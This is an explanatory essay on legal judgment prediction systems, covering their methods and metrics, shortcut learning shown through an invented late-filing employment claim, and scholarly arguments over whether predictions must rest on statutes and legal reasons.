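# Holding predictive legal AI to statutes, procedural rules and legal reasons

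## How legal outcomes are predicted and what a legal reason is

Legal judgment prediction means using a program to predict a court's decision from a description of the case. Reed Lawlor argued in the American Bar Association's journal in 1963 that computers would one day analyse and forecast judicial decisions, and by the 1970s researchers were trying it on tax cases. Most current systems are learned models, which rely on patterns in training examples, usually the texts of past judgments, instead of rules that people wrote. Many lawyers object that such a system follows statistical regularities instead of the law. Weighing that objection requires knowing how the programs arrive at an outcome and what a court accepts as a reason for one.

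### What the programs take in and put out

Programs that predict legal outcomes usually take a few paragraphs on the facts as input, though some take a list of coded features instead. The output depends on the court. The European Court of Human Rights rules on complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights, so a program for that court predicts whether the state violated a given article of the Convention. The US Supreme Court mostly reviews the decisions of lower courts, so a program for that court predicts whether it will affirm or reverse. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) covers the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. It sorts 33,158 claims into win, loss and other, where "other" covers results such as an order to submit more evidence. One tribunal judgment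 settles 2.5 claims on average, so a single label per case would misdescribe the result for a worker who wins on unpaid wages and loses on discrimination.

Systems that predict criminal judgments, many of them built on Chinese cases, usually predict the applicable article of law, the charge and the sentence. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes this triplet as the dominant approach in criminal cases, and *RLJP* (2025), which presents one such system, writes a judgment as *j* = (article, charge, prison term). CAIL2018, a widely used Chinese dataset, contains 2.6 million cases, and *MultiJustice* (2025) adds a dataset of cases with several defendants and several charges. The newest systems give a language model search tools. The one in *LegalEvolver* (2026) searches 491 articles of criminal law, along with precedents, judicial interpretations and sentencing guidelines, before it makes a prediction.

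Programs that estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend fall outside the definition. In *The legal prediction industry*, Bex and Prakken (2020) call them "algorithmic experts" because, like expert witnesses, they provide an answer to a factual question, and the judge then weighs that answer.

Parties want predictions to help them decide whether to sue or settle. Bex and Prakken point out that a company that is often in court profits even if the program is only slightly more accurate than the employee who makes the same estimates. Investors want predictions because a Supreme Court ruling can move a share price. Academic researchers use predictive models to study what influences judges. Courts might use them to prioritize applications in which a violation looks likely. Whether a judge should consult a prediction when deciding a case is far more contentious.

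The user also determines what information the program may use. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, observe that an applicant to Strasbourg has only their own account of events, while a law firm has its written submissions. Yet most researchers use the facts section of the finished judgment as input, which risks outcome leakage, where the input contains information that exists only because the court has already decided. The word "prediction" obscures this difference because in machine learning it includes labelling a case that ended years ago, while lawyers use it to mean a forecast.

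### Three kinds of predictor

Bex and Prakken (2021), in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, sort prediction programs by whether they use legally relevant factors, case metadata, or the text of the case.

Factors are patterns of fact that lawyers recognise as favouring one side. In an American trade-secret dispute, a non-disclosure agreement signed by the defendant helps the plaintiff, while a secret that anyone could have worked out by taking the product apart hurts the plaintiff. A person marks the factors present in each case, and the program compares them with those in decided cases. In 1974 Ejan Mackaay and Pierre Robillard predicted a type of Canadian tax case by the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new case the outcome of the most similar old ones. Later programs for trade secrets, by Kevin Ashley and his doctoral students, reached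 accuracies of up to 88% and 92%. Such a program can explain its predictions in terms a lawyer would use, for example that the plaintiff should win because plaintiffs won earlier cases with the same factors. But marking the factors is laborious and itself involves legal interpretation.

*A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016) predicts outcomes from metadata, which are facts about a case that have no bearing on its merits. It uses the identity of each justice, the month of argument, the court the case came from, the subject area, and how often each justice had voted to reverse in the past. The model is a random forest, which builds many decision trees, each a branching series of questions about the case, on different samples of the data and averages their answers. For every term from 1816 to 2015, the model trained only on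 earlier terms, as a real forecaster would have to. It got 70.2% of about 28,000 case outcomes right, which is slightly more accurate than always guessing the most frequent outcome of the previous ten terms (67.5%). Katz and colleagues chose ten terms with hindsight, which favours the guess.

The text of the case is the input that most later work uses. Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, took 584 judgments on the Convention's Articles 3 (torture and inhuman treatment), 6 (fair trial) and 8 (private and family life), half of them violations. They cut out the part in which the court announces the result. From the rest they counted the 2,000 most frequent sequences of one to four words and grouped sequences that occur in similar cases into 30 topics. A support vector machine then learned a weight *w* for each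 feature *x* and added them up:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

A model predicts a violation when a case's score is above zero. Under Article 3, a topic with the words "prison", "detainee", "food" and "overcrowding" had a weight of +11.7, and one with "sentence", "life" and "imprisonment" had a weight of −17.4. The researchers trained each model on nine tenths of the cases and tested it on the remaining tenth, in rotation. The best version averaged 79% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers used the judgments in place of the applications and briefs, which they could not obtain.

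The weights look sensible here because prison overcrowding does lead to violations, but a model's weights need not be sensible. In a later Strasbourg model that Bex and Prakken discuss in their 2020 article, the phrases that best predicted a violation were "district prosecution office", "the district prosecutor" and "the first applicant", none of which a lawyer could use to argue a case.

### Accuracy and macro-F1

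Accuracy, the share of correct answers, misleads when one outcome is common. Strasbourg finds a violation in about 76% of its decisions, so a program that always answered "violation" would be 76% accurate without reading a word. Researchers therefore often report macro-F1, which starts from two numbers for each outcome class. Precision is the share of the program's predictions of that class that are right, and recall is the share of the real cases in that class that the program finds. The two combine as

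F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores, with every class counting equally. The always-"violation" program has precision 0.76 and recall 1 for violations, hence an F1 of 0.86. For non-violations its F1 is 0. Its macro-F1 is 0.43, which gives a fairer idea of what it can do.

Accuracy and F1 can differ widely on the same task. *The Judge Variable* lists a 2018 model by Zhong that predicted 94.9% of charges correctly in a set of about a million Chinese cases but had an F1 of only 49.1 out of 100. Such a gap can arise when a model does badly on rare charges. Watson and colleagues' best model reached a macro-F1 of about 0.62 on the Employment Tribunal's three outcomes. Legal experts working from the same short summaries reached about 0.51, but outcome leakage makes the comparison less reliable.

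### The form of a legal rule

A statutory rule comes close to an if-then sentence. It has elements, the conditions that must hold before its consequence follows, and often an exception:

IF element 1 AND element 2 AND NOT exception THEN consequence

Rules like this are defeasible, meaning that they hold unless someone shows an exception. Santosh, Ashley and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Supporting Legal Argumentation with NLP*, add that a rule that seems to apply can also be overridden by a conflicting rule of higher rank. Some terms in a rule's elements, such as "reasonable", have open texture, which means that the text does not settle how they apply to new facts, so courts must decide.

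Judges apply a rule by a legal syllogism, in which the major premise is the rule, the minor premise is the facts of the case, and the conclusion is the decision. According to *Universal Legal Article Prediction via Tight Collaboration* (2025), the Roman jurist Ulpian first set out this sequence. A legal reason supplies the premises with a rule that applies and a fact that meets or fails one of its conditions. Bex and Prakken's 2020 article uses the accused's neighbourhood as an example of a factor that may predict a sentence but is not a legal reason for it. If a criminal judge thinks it relevant that the accused would lose a job by going to prison, a learned model may find that neighbourhood predicts the sentence, because employment correlates with neighbourhood. But no judge could write that one accomplice goes to prison because he lives in the Bronx while the other does not because he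 lives on the Upper East Side.

Procedural rules govern how a case is brought, proved and decided. They include time limits and the burden of proof, which determines who loses if neither side proves a point. Such rules can end a case before the court considers its merits. Applicants to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg must first have used the remedies available at home. In 2015, single judges rejected about 78,700 applications on this and similar grounds, while the court gave 891 judgments on the merits. Aletras and colleagues note that the court does not report the rejected cases. A program trained on its published judgments therefore gets little data on the rules that end most applications.

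Procedure also affects how much a past decision supports a party in a later case. Donald Berman and Carole Hafner pointed out in 1991 that a defendant's victory on a procedural point may give no support to a defendant in a new case with the same facts if the court must now decide the merits. A dataset that records only who won does not distinguish a procedural victory from a victory on the merits.

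### An invented example: the late claim

Take an imaginary employment statute with two rules.

1. A dismissal is unfair if the employer shows no fair reason for it.
2. A claim filed more than 90 days after the dismissal is inadmissible unless timely filing was impracticable.

Ms Hale's employer dismissed her on 1 March and has never given a reason. Her lawyer filed the claim 100 days later, on 9 June, though nothing had prevented an earlier filing. The claim is inadmissible under rule 2, so the court does not consider rule 1, under which she would have won.

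Suppose a model learns from 1,000 decided claims. Of the 400 claimants with lawyers, 280 won; of the 600 without, 180 won. The model learns this difference and predicts success for anyone with a lawyer, including Ms Hale. The correlation is real, perhaps because lawyers turn away weak cases and usually file on time. But having a lawyer is not an element of either rule. It is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the outcome without being a legal ground for it.

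Training does little to correct the error because the deadline barely affects the model's overall accuracy, even though the deadline alone decides Ms Hale's case. The model predicts 280 of the represented cases and 420 of the others correctly, an accuracy of 70%. If only eight represented claimants filed late without excuse, learning rule 2 would raise that to 70.8%.

Changing the facts one at a time separates the rules from the shortcut. In every row the employer has shown no fair reason.

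| Filing | Lawyer | Result under the statute | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 100, no obstacle | Yes | Claim fails | Success |
| Day 100, claimant in a coma until day 95 | Yes | Claim succeeds | Success |
| Day 60 | Yes | Claim succeeds | Success |
| Day 60 | No | Claim succeeds | Failure |

The prediction for the claimant in a coma is correct, and the coma played no part in it.

### Written rules, learned models and combinations

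A rule-based system is a program that applies legal rules people have translated into a formal language, a step called formalisation. In a landmark 1986 example, Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and others published the British Nationality Act as a program in the logic language Prolog. A rule-based system would easily handle Ms Hale's deadline, because given the two dates it can compute that 100 days is more than 90. It cannot determine whether filing was "impracticable", which is a matter of open texture, unless someone supplies the answer.

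For Dutch dismissal law, Bex and Prakken contrast the tool Mag Ontslag, which is built on explicit legal rules, with LexIQ, which makes more statistical predictions.

Hybrid systems, which the technical literature calls "neuro-symbolic", combine written rules with a learned model. In the dismissal example, the learned model might extract the dates, the employer's stated reason and any obstacle to filing from the case file, and the written rules would then determine the result. Ashley and Brüninghaus proposed an early system of this kind in 2009, in which a text classifier found the factors in trade-secret cases and a separate model of the legal issues predicted the outcome from them.

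Some hybrid systems pass the last step to a solver, a program that uses logic to work out what follows from a set of formal statements or whether they contradict each other. If a language model concludes that Ms Hale's claim is admissible, the solver receives that conclusion along with rule 2, the 100 days and the statement that nothing prevented timely filing, and reports a contradiction. But if the model has misread the filing date as 9 May, the solver finds no contradiction.

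## The view that a prediction must rest on the law

Some lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists hold that a court can use a program's prediction only if the program reached it on legal grounds. In the example of the late claim, they would object to the model's correct prediction for the claimant in a coma as well as its wrong prediction for Ms Hale. They aim most of their arguments at judges who consult predictions, and some of them accept that a litigant or an insurer might sensibly use the same program.

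### Bench-Capon on learning from past decisions

Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, has worked for decades on programs that reason with legal rules and cases. His essay *The Need for Good Old Fashioned AI and Law* (2020) defends the older way of building them, using knowledge that a specialist has gathered from lawyers. He wrote it in 2019, soon after the program AlphaZero had learned chess by playing against itself, without help from human chess knowledge. He thinks a program could not teach itself law from decided cases in the same way.

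One of his reasons is that a model learns from past decisions, while a judge who decides a new case makes a rule that constrains later ones. That rule should be consistent with the old decisions, but it may broaden, narrow or reinterpret them. Suppose courts have excused late employment claims only when the claimant was ill, and a new claimant missed the deadline because the court's website failed on the last day. A model can learn from the old cases that illness excuses lateness. But the judge has to settle whether timely filing was also "impracticable" for this claimant, and later claimants will rely on the answer.

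Bench-Capon also argues that success in law cannot be measured as a percentage. A learned model succeeds if it classifies enough new cases correctly, as the Strasbourg model of Aletras and colleagues did with 79%. A judge's ruling has no independent fact to match, because the judge has the power to decide what the law is in that case. The ruling succeeds if other lawyers accept it and it survives any appeal, so it needs a justification that persuades them. He adds that nobody would knowingly adopt a system that decided 20% of cases wrongly, and that systems built on legal knowledge are often more than 90% accurate. This comparison is in tension with his claim that percentages do not apply. Those older systems also had an easier task, since many worked on small collections of cases in which people had already marked the relevant factors.

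Bench-Capon's main complaint is that learned models do not explain their predictions. The Strasbourg researchers listed the words with the greatest weight, but one list that pointed towards a violation of the right to a fair trial began with "court, applicant, article, judgment, case, law", and no lawyer would argue from those words. Some learning methods produce rules, but they tend to support a rule with the number of cases that fit it, which leaves open whether it applies to the case at hand. A lawyer has to say why a court should follow one rule rather than a rival one. Much of the oral argument in the US Supreme Court is about that choice, and the two sides appeal to the purposes and values behind each rule. Bench-Capon also does not accept good results as a sign that a program has found the right rules, because in his own 1993 experiment a highly accurate neural network had not learned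 all of them.

Past decisions can also make poor training data. A court gives more weight to one landmark ruling by senior judges than to a thousand routine ones, but a learning program needs many cases. HYPO, an early program that argued from precedents, used fewer than 30. Some old decisions apply doctrine that courts have since abandoned, and higher courts have explicitly overturned others. A legal expert would have to remove these from the training data, and too few cases might then remain.

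Many past decisions are also wrong. Bench-Capon cites experiments suggesting that officials erred in more than 20% of decisions under the Dutch General Assistance Act, and a UK parliamentary report that put the error rate for Disability Living Allowance at 50%. Officials make such mistakes most often in routine, high-volume work, which is also the work that governments most want to automate. If judges have been biased, a model must reproduce the bias to predict their decisions accurately, even though the bias should not be there. By contrast, a person can read a written rule and reject it if it is biased.

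Bench-Capon rejects machine learning for some legal tasks but recommends it for e-discovery, the search through thousands of documents for those relevant to a lawsuit. His reasons are that people can check the results against an agreed standard and that a few irrelevant documents do little harm.

### From a test score to the case before the judge

In 2018 a Dutch judge said that judges would soon have to explain why they deviated from an algorithm's prediction, and that those who did so too often would have a problem. Prakken (2024), in *What information does an algorithmic legal judgment prediction give?*, argues that this makes sense only if a good program's prediction is the normal decision of the case, from which a judge should depart only in special circumstances. He and Floris Bex had argued in 2021 that a program's test results cannot show that its prediction is the normal decision.

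Bex and Prakken start from what they call the decision probability, which is the probability that an arbitrary competent and rational judge would decide X in a case, given that the program predicts X. They write it as

Pr(X | "X")

where "X" in quotation marks is the prediction and X without them is the judge's decision. Precision seems to supply this number. Suppose that it is 80% for predicted wins.

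But precision is a frequency among cases that courts have already decided, whereas the judge wants a degree of belief about one undecided case. Getting from the frequency to the belief takes two steps.

Inferring a program's accuracy on future cases from its accuracy on test cases requires three assumptions. Judges must go on deciding on the same grounds, the mix of case types must stay the same, and the program must have made its test predictions for the right reasons. Each can fail. Moral and political opinions shift, new judges bring different views, and a program may have learned inessential features of its training data.

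If all three hold, the 80% describes future cases in general for which the program predicts a win, but the judge still has to apply it to the case before her. She may do that only if nothing else about the case bears on its outcome. That assumption is harmless for an urn of coloured balls, because the balls differ only in colour. A judge, however, knows other facts from the file. The model in the late-claim example is right in 70% of the cases where it predicts success, but a judge who knows Ms Hale's two dates and the deadline knows that her claim must fail.

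Every case belongs to many classes, such as claims that the program predicts will succeed, claims by people with lawyers and claims filed late without excuse, and the share of wins differs from class to class. Philosophers call the problem of choosing among them the reference-class problem. A rational person uses the class that matches everything she knows. Prakken illustrates this with Claudia, who is Italian. If 98% of Italians eat pasta at least once a week, it may seem 98% likely that Claudia does, until one learns that she has a pasta allergy. To find the right class, a judge has to think about the particulars of the case, which she would have done without the program.

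### An invented example: clear cases and hard cases

Bex and Prakken describe a hypothetical predictor that is always right in clear cases and often wrong in hard ones. If such a program predicts 1,000 wins, 700 in clear cases and 300 in hard ones, its average accuracy can hide how often it is wrong in the hard cases.

| Type of case | Predicted wins | Actual wins | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 700 | 700 | 100% |
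| Hard | 300 | 100 | 33% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |

The overall figure is the weighted average of the other two: 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 33% = 80%. A judge needs no help with the clear cases. In the hard ones, where she might want to know what her colleagues would do, two out of three predicted wins are losses. The program does not mark which cases are hard, and a judge who works that out herself has already done most of the thinking the prediction might have saved her.

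The reference-class argument shows that 80% is the wrong number for the judge's case, but the example does not support Prakken's broader conclusion that predictions give judges no useful information at all. How informative a predicted win is in a hard case depends on how often claimants win hard cases overall. If they win a third of them, the prediction adds nothing. If they win only a tenth, a claimant with a predicted win is more than three times as likely to win as the average claimant in a hard case, and a judge who wanted to know her colleagues' likely view would learn something.

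*Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested how well four language models could predict every case that the US Supreme Court decided on the merits after argument in its October 2025 term. The usual measures made the models look better than they were, because much of their accuracy on individual justices' votes came from the court's ordinary ideological alignment rather than from analysis of the case. The models predicted too many ideological splits, particularly in politically charged cases that the court resolved on narrow, often technical legal grounds.

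### Objections to the reference-class argument

Bex and Prakken consider several defences of relying on the statistic. Often nobody has figures for the narrower class, so a judge might stick to the only figure available. They call this a fallacy, because it treats everything else she knows as irrelevant. A related objection is that a measured frequency has a firmer basis than one person's estimate. In response, they return to the urn, which contains 80% red balls and 20% blue ones, and from which somebody draws a ball from the top. With no other information, 80% is the right probability for red. But if the person who filled the urn explains that he put in the red balls first and the blue ones afterwards, and did not shake it, it would be irrational to go on believing in 80%, even though the count of balls is exact and the new probability is only an estimate.

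Researchers could instead measure precision separately for each type of case. Bex and Prakken like the idea in theory, but say that choosing the types amounts to modelling the legally relevant reasons, which a purely statistical predictor was meant to avoid. Splitting the cases also leaves few in each group. If the 300 hard cases above fell into ten equal types, each would have 30, and a measured precision of 33% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

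Many programs also attach a probability to each prediction, Pr(X | F), where F is the set of features that represents the case. Bex and Prakken reply that a program can give a high probability to a wrong answer, and that some programs over- or underestimate probabilities because this improves their classifications. This reply is weaker than the others, since researchers can test whether predictions given an 80% probability are correct 80% of the time, and correct the probabilities if they are not. A better reply is that the judge usually knows more about the case than F includes. As programs use more of the case file, F comes closer to what the judge knows, and this reply becomes somewhat weaker.

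The objection from medicine is that a program need not be perfect if it outperforms people, as doctors accept for programs that recognise skin cancer. But those programs perform the same task as doctors, and a laboratory can examine the cells to see whether the doctor or the program was right. A judge decides a case, while a legal program predicts what the judge will decide. If the judge gets the law wrong and the program predicted that decision, the prediction still counts as a success. Bex and Prakken write, "Correctly predicting a decision is not the same as predicting a correct decision." Prakken notes that programs that predict reoffending are different because judges make that estimate too.

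### Consistency and errors in the long run

Supporters say that predictive programs would make courts more consistent. Bex and Prakken, in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2021), argue that this depends on what consistency means. If it means that different judges would decide the same case alike, a government could guarantee it by ordering every judge to follow one program. The program's accuracy would then rise to 100% whatever it predicted, and its mistakes would tend to become the law. If consistency means that judges treat similar cases alike, a prediction alone does not help, because it does not show which cases are similar. A program that works with word patterns may treat two texts as the same even when they differ by a few words that change the legal result.

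Bex and Prakken concede more on a third meaning, which is the gambler's aim of being right as often as possible over many bets. If research showed that judges make fewer mistakes by always following the program than by studying each case, they would see no principled reason against relying on it, provided that the legal system aims to minimise errors in the long run. Banks have a similar aim. A bank that lends according to statistics about classes of customers limits its losses, even though it turns away some people who would have repaid. A rejected customer would rather have had the bank look at her own circumstances, and a litigant would likewise want the court to look at her own case. Bex and Prakken believe that most legal procedures exist mainly to do justice in the individual case, but they call the choice a matter of legal policy.

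Given this concession, the reference-class argument alone does not refute someone who cares only about the number of errors, and the disagreement becomes one about what courts are for. Testing the supposition is also difficult, for a reason that Bex and Prakken's own argument brings out. To count a judge's mistakes, researchers need a standard of correct decisions other than judges' decisions.

They conclude that if a predictor can help a judge at all, it does so through its explanation. They therefore look to knowledge-based predictors, which apply a model of legal reasoning and can show the steps in that reasoning. Even a legally sound explanation does not turn the program's test score into a probability for the case. They advise judges to assess the explanation itself, as lawyers already do with arguments in journals, and to ignore the fact that a program with good statistics predicted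 the outcome.

Researchers would have to test with users whether such explanations improve decisions. Prakken cites an older example, Tessec, a Dutch expert system for officials who decide on social benefits. Before its introduction 34 of 50 cases contained errors, and afterwards 18 of 50 did. A before-and-after comparison on 50 cases cannot exclude other causes, and more than a third of the decisions were still faulty. But the study measured whether the system helped its users, which accuracy on a test set does not.

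### Ebrahimi Afrouzi on correct outcomes without a rationale

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that even a program that never made a mistake should not replace a judge. The paper uses a thought experiment about two creatures that reproduce every judgment word for word. A Martian knows the position of every particle in the universe and calculates from the laws of physics what ink a judge's printer will put on the page. A "syntax monster" works out the same text from statistical patterns in all the texts ever written.

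Suppose people appoint these creatures as judges, and one of them orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. Tom asks why. Answering truthfully, the Martian would say that certain particles were in a certain arrangement, and the monster would say that certain characters occur with a certain regularity in other texts. Neither answers Tom's question, because he is asking what justifies the order, not what led to it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably chuckle and leave without paying.

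The argument is that people in any desirable legal system expect a judge to reach the right outcome for a reason that is at least a candidate for justifying it. Data-driven AI reaches its outputs from correlations, which are not even candidates for justifying an order. So its decisions lack something that a legal decision needs, however accurate the system becomes. The defect matters only where the basis of a decision matters. A market forecast is no worse if the monster writes it instead of an economist, since economists also work from causes and correlations.

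The law professor Eugene Volokh has proposed that a persuasive written opinion should be enough, whatever process produced the result. Ebrahimi Afrouzi grants that an AI judge could write an opinion indistinguishable from a human one, but denies that the opinion would contain the basis of the decision. The opinion would be a justification supplied afterwards, which a bystander could also have written for the Martian. Volokh might answer that the basis should not matter if the supplied reasons are good, a position with roots in Oliver Wendell Holmes's definition of law as prophecies of what courts will do. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's response concerns cases that have no single right answer in advance. In those cases, the outcome is right partly because a defensible process produced it, and a process that decides by reasons is easier to defend than one that decides by correlations. Having a human judge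 check every AI decision from scratch might cure the defect, but then the AI would save no work.

One objection is that human judges are no different, since neurons have no knowledge of law either. Ebrahimi Afrouzi compares neurons with the electrical activity in a computer's circuits, and a judge's conscious reasoning with the algorithm that runs on those circuits. At that higher level, the judge has reasons and the algorithm has only statistics. The argument is most vulnerable here, because a defender of AI judges can say that the statistics are themselves the lower level, and that a model trained on them might apply rules at a higher one. The paper rules this out by assumption. It covers only technology that works by correlation, and a note sets aside machines with genuine legal rationales as fiction. Juries are also a difficulty, since they return verdicts without giving reasons. Ebrahimi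 Afrouzi responds tentatively and admits that the argument may have to exclude jury trials.

### Pasquale and Cashwell on the jurisprudence of behaviorism

Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, discuss a real system, the Strasbourg model of Aletras and colleagues. They compare its method to forecasting a storm from records of 10,000 earlier storms without understanding the atmosphere. They say that using this method on courts treats a judge the way the psychologist B. F. Skinner treated the mind, as a box that turns inputs into outputs. In their view, the only aim is then to predict the judge, and persuading her no longer matters.

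Pasquale and Cashwell object that the model's features have no legal meaning. The most predictive group of words for the right to private and family life included "son", "body", "result" and "russian". These words may well come from a cluster of similar complaints about a relative's death. But Pasquale and Cashwell warn that a court using the model to prioritise applications, as Aletras and colleagues had suggested, might favour cases about sons over cases about daughters, or Russian applicants over Polish ones. They think this could deny due process, which entitles each person to have a court hear her case on its own merits rather than on its resemblance to a category.

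They also suspect that many of the correlations are accidents. They write that a researcher with enough data about the judges' shirt buttons and breakfasts might also raise accuracy from 50% to 79%. This overstates the point, because accidental patterns usually fail a test on cases left out of training, and the Strasbourg model passed that test. But the test cannot distinguish a real legal reason from a pattern that holds throughout the court's published judgments and is still not a legal ground.

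Predictive models could also spread a court's bias. An analyst may discover that judges have been biased against some class of claimants and then sell the same model to law firms, which may stop taking those claimants' cases. Defenders of opaque programs sometimes answer that a judge's thinking is opaque too. Pasquale and Cashwell reply that judges have to explain important decisions, and that people can question and rebuke them for discrimination. They expect the programs to become more accurate but say this would not change their position, because accuracy does not make a biased pattern fair and richer litigants would get the best software first. They want litigants who use such programs to tell the judge and the other side.

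### Markou on anticipation and judgment

Christopher Markou, a legal scholar at the University of Nottingham, argues in *Judged in Advance* that law's authority depends on a distinction between anticipating a judgment and giving one (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Markou on Judged in Advance*, 2026). He finds the same sequence in H. L. A. Hart, Lon Fuller and Ronald Dworkin, who disagree about much else: people act, a court judges what they did, and its public reasons settle what the law meant for their conduct. Forecasts reverse this order once lawyers use them to decide which cases to bring, when to settle and how to argue. The forecast then takes effect before any judge has spoken, and managing expectations replaces giving reasons. In Markou's view, this erodes the freedom to act first and be judged later.

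Lawyers forecast outcomes long before computers did, and clients settled cases on their advice. The argument therefore holds only if machine forecasts differ from a lawyer's hunch, for example because everyone consults the same few models or because people stop discussing a case when they see a figure such as 80% but would have kept talking after a hunch. Only empirical research can show how far this has happened.

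In the working paper *Engineered Autopoiesis*, Markou (2026) attacks *The Legal Singularity*, a 2023 book in which Abdi Aidid and Benjamin Alarie foresee a legal order where computation resolves nearly every legal question immediately. As evidence, they cite their own models for a doctrine of US tax law, which predict outcomes with over 90% accuracy. Markou accepts the figure but disputes its significance. He and Simon Deakin had earlier compared appeals and repeated litigation to backpropagation, the procedure by which a neural network corrects itself after errors. In their view, machine learning can model that part of law but not what they call forward-propagation, in which a court extends old concepts to new facts and so breaks from precedent while applying it. This develops Bench-Capon's point that rulings are forward-looking.

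Markou adds a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. People revise an ordinary expectation when events prove it wrong, but they keep a legal norm when someone breaks it, and call the breach a theft or a default. Courts can uphold norms in this way and still revise them, because procedure takes time and gives people occasions to contest a norm in hearings, appeals and later cases. Markou calls this "structured friction" and opposes removing it for the sake of speed. He does not deny that courts are slow, expensive and unequal, but he argues that removing the friction would move discretion to places that litigants can hardly reach, such as the choice of training data and the thresholds in a program.

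### If a system did apply the rules

Several of these objections would not apply to a program that took Ms Hale's dates, found the 90-day rule, checked the exception and rejected her claim on that basis. It would meet Bench-Capon's demand for an explanation, at least in cases where nobody disputes which rule governs. It would also meet Ebrahimi Afrouzi's demand for a rationale, which is deliberately modest. Ebrahimi Afrouzi says that many human judgments are close to mechanical rule-following, and that even those meet the demand, because "there is a rule that we should do so" is the right kind of answer to Tom. Pasquale and Cashwell could not complain that the program's grounds have no legal meaning.

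However, the rule would have to produce the decision. A model that reached its answer through the shortcut about lawyers and then cited the 90-day rule would be like the syntax monster with a well-written opinion.

Hybrid systems are harder to classify. Ebrahimi Afrouzi discusses a program that predicts whether a person would regard a social media post as hate speech and then applies an if-then rule against hate speech, and still classes it as a predictor of human judgment. But in discussing juries in the same paper, Ebrahimi Afrouzi allows that correlations may be a proper basis for findings of fact. If so, a hybrid system's learned model could properly be used to find the date Ms Hale filed, but not to decide whether timely filing was "impracticable", which is partly a question of law.

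The reference-class argument would still hold, since a program that applied rules correctly in 95% of test cases would not necessarily have a 95% chance of being right in the next one. But the argument would matter less, because the judge could check the rule and the facts instead, as Bex and Prakken recommend.

Bench-Capon's point about looking back would still hold for some cases, and it would apply to his own systems too. Written rules also record the law as it stood when they were written, and they don't cover the claimant whose deadline passed while the court's website was broken. Their advantage over a learned model here is that a person can see the gap and amend the rule.

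Almost all of Markou's argument would still hold. He grants that a computational system may use the same rules and facts as a court, but objects that it connects and revises them differently. A program that applied the statute perfectly would give the parties a more reliable forecast, and so a stronger reason to act on it before a judge heard them. Pasquale and Cashwell's concern about unequal access would also remain as long as only one side could afford the program.

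## The view that accurate results are enough

Other lawyers and scholars think a prediction needs no legal grounds as long as it is right often enough. A client choosing between a settlement and a hearing wants to know what the court will do, and a program that forecasts this well is useful to her however it works. A few writers go further and say a program could replace the judge if its results were as good as a judge's.

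### Holmes on law as prophecy

In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described the study of law as the study of prediction. People pay lawyers to tell them when courts are likely to use the power of the state against them. Holmes advised his audience to look at the law as a "bad man" would, who cares nothing for ethics but wants to keep his money and stay out of prison. This man wants to know what the courts of Massachusetts or England are likely to do, not whether a rule follows from reason or morality. Holmes largely agreed with him, and said that by the law he meant "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". On this view, the duty to keep a contract is a prediction that whoever breaks it will have to pay damages.

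On this account, a program that forecast judgments reliably would give the bad man all he wants to know about the law. Holmes also wrote that the future of legal study belonged to "the man of statistics and the master of economics", but he was talking about reform, so the remark gives predictive software less support than it seems to. He wanted lawyers to find out whether inherited rules still did any good, for example whether punishment deters crime.

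Holmes also explained that lawyers ignore facts that don't help predict what a court will do. A lawyer leaves out that his client wore a white hat when he signed a contract, because no court will rule differently on account of the hat. On this view, if claimants with lawyers really do win more often, a forecaster has no reason to ignore whether a claimant has one. But the model that predicted success for Ms Hale is faulty by the same standard, because her claim is late and will fail.

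The account offers little support for a court that gives results without reasons. Holmes thought judges had a duty to weigh the social advantages of the rules they laid down, and that their reluctance to do so left the real grounds of their judgments unstated and often unconscious. He considered law more rational when every rule served a definite end and people could say why they wanted that end.

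### What a party needs to know

Suppose a claim against an employer is worth £20,000 if it succeeds, and a hearing would cost each side £3,000. If both sides put the claimant's chance at 70%, she expects 0.7 × £20,000 − £3,000 = £11,000 from a hearing, and the employer expects to lose 0.7 × £20,000 + £3,000 = £17,000. Any settlement between those sums suits both. But suppose she thinks her chance is 90% and the employer thinks it is 40%. She will accept no less than £15,000, the employer will pay no more than £11,000, and they go to a hearing. A forecast that both sides trusted would let them settle and save the cost of the hearing. For this calculation, they need the probability that the claim will succeed, but not the legal reasons.

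Lawyers have always supplied rough versions of such numbers. *Legal Judgment Prediction (LJP) Amid the Advent of Autonomous AI Legal Reasoning* (Eliot, 2020) quotes earlier researchers who observed that lawyers have to predict decisions to advise clients and plan litigation. The reference-class argument applies to parties too, because a client also knows things about her case that the program does not. But she can adjust the forecast for what she knows, and it only has to be better than the estimate she would otherwise have used.

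Reasons become useful to her once she decides to fight, because she then has to know what to prove. The invented model from the late-claim example could mislead her into thinking that hiring a lawyer would save a claim that is already past its deadline.

Benjamin Alarie, co-author of *The Legal Singularity*, presents prediction as useful to lawyers and the public. A taxpayer could use his models of a US tax doctrine to find out how a court would probably treat an arrangement before she enters into it. In *Can AI Make Justice More Just?*, an interview with Shane Tews (2026), he discusses how AI could speed up lawyers' work and make the legal system more accessible. The argument from access is that many people never learn whether they have a good claim because they cannot pay a lawyer to assess it.

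In *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?* (1977), the law professor Anthony D'Amato used similar reasoning about psychotherapy. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written a program that imitated a therapist, was appalled when psychiatrists proposed using such programs on patients. D'Amato replied that most people could not afford a human therapist, so their choice was between a computer and nothing.

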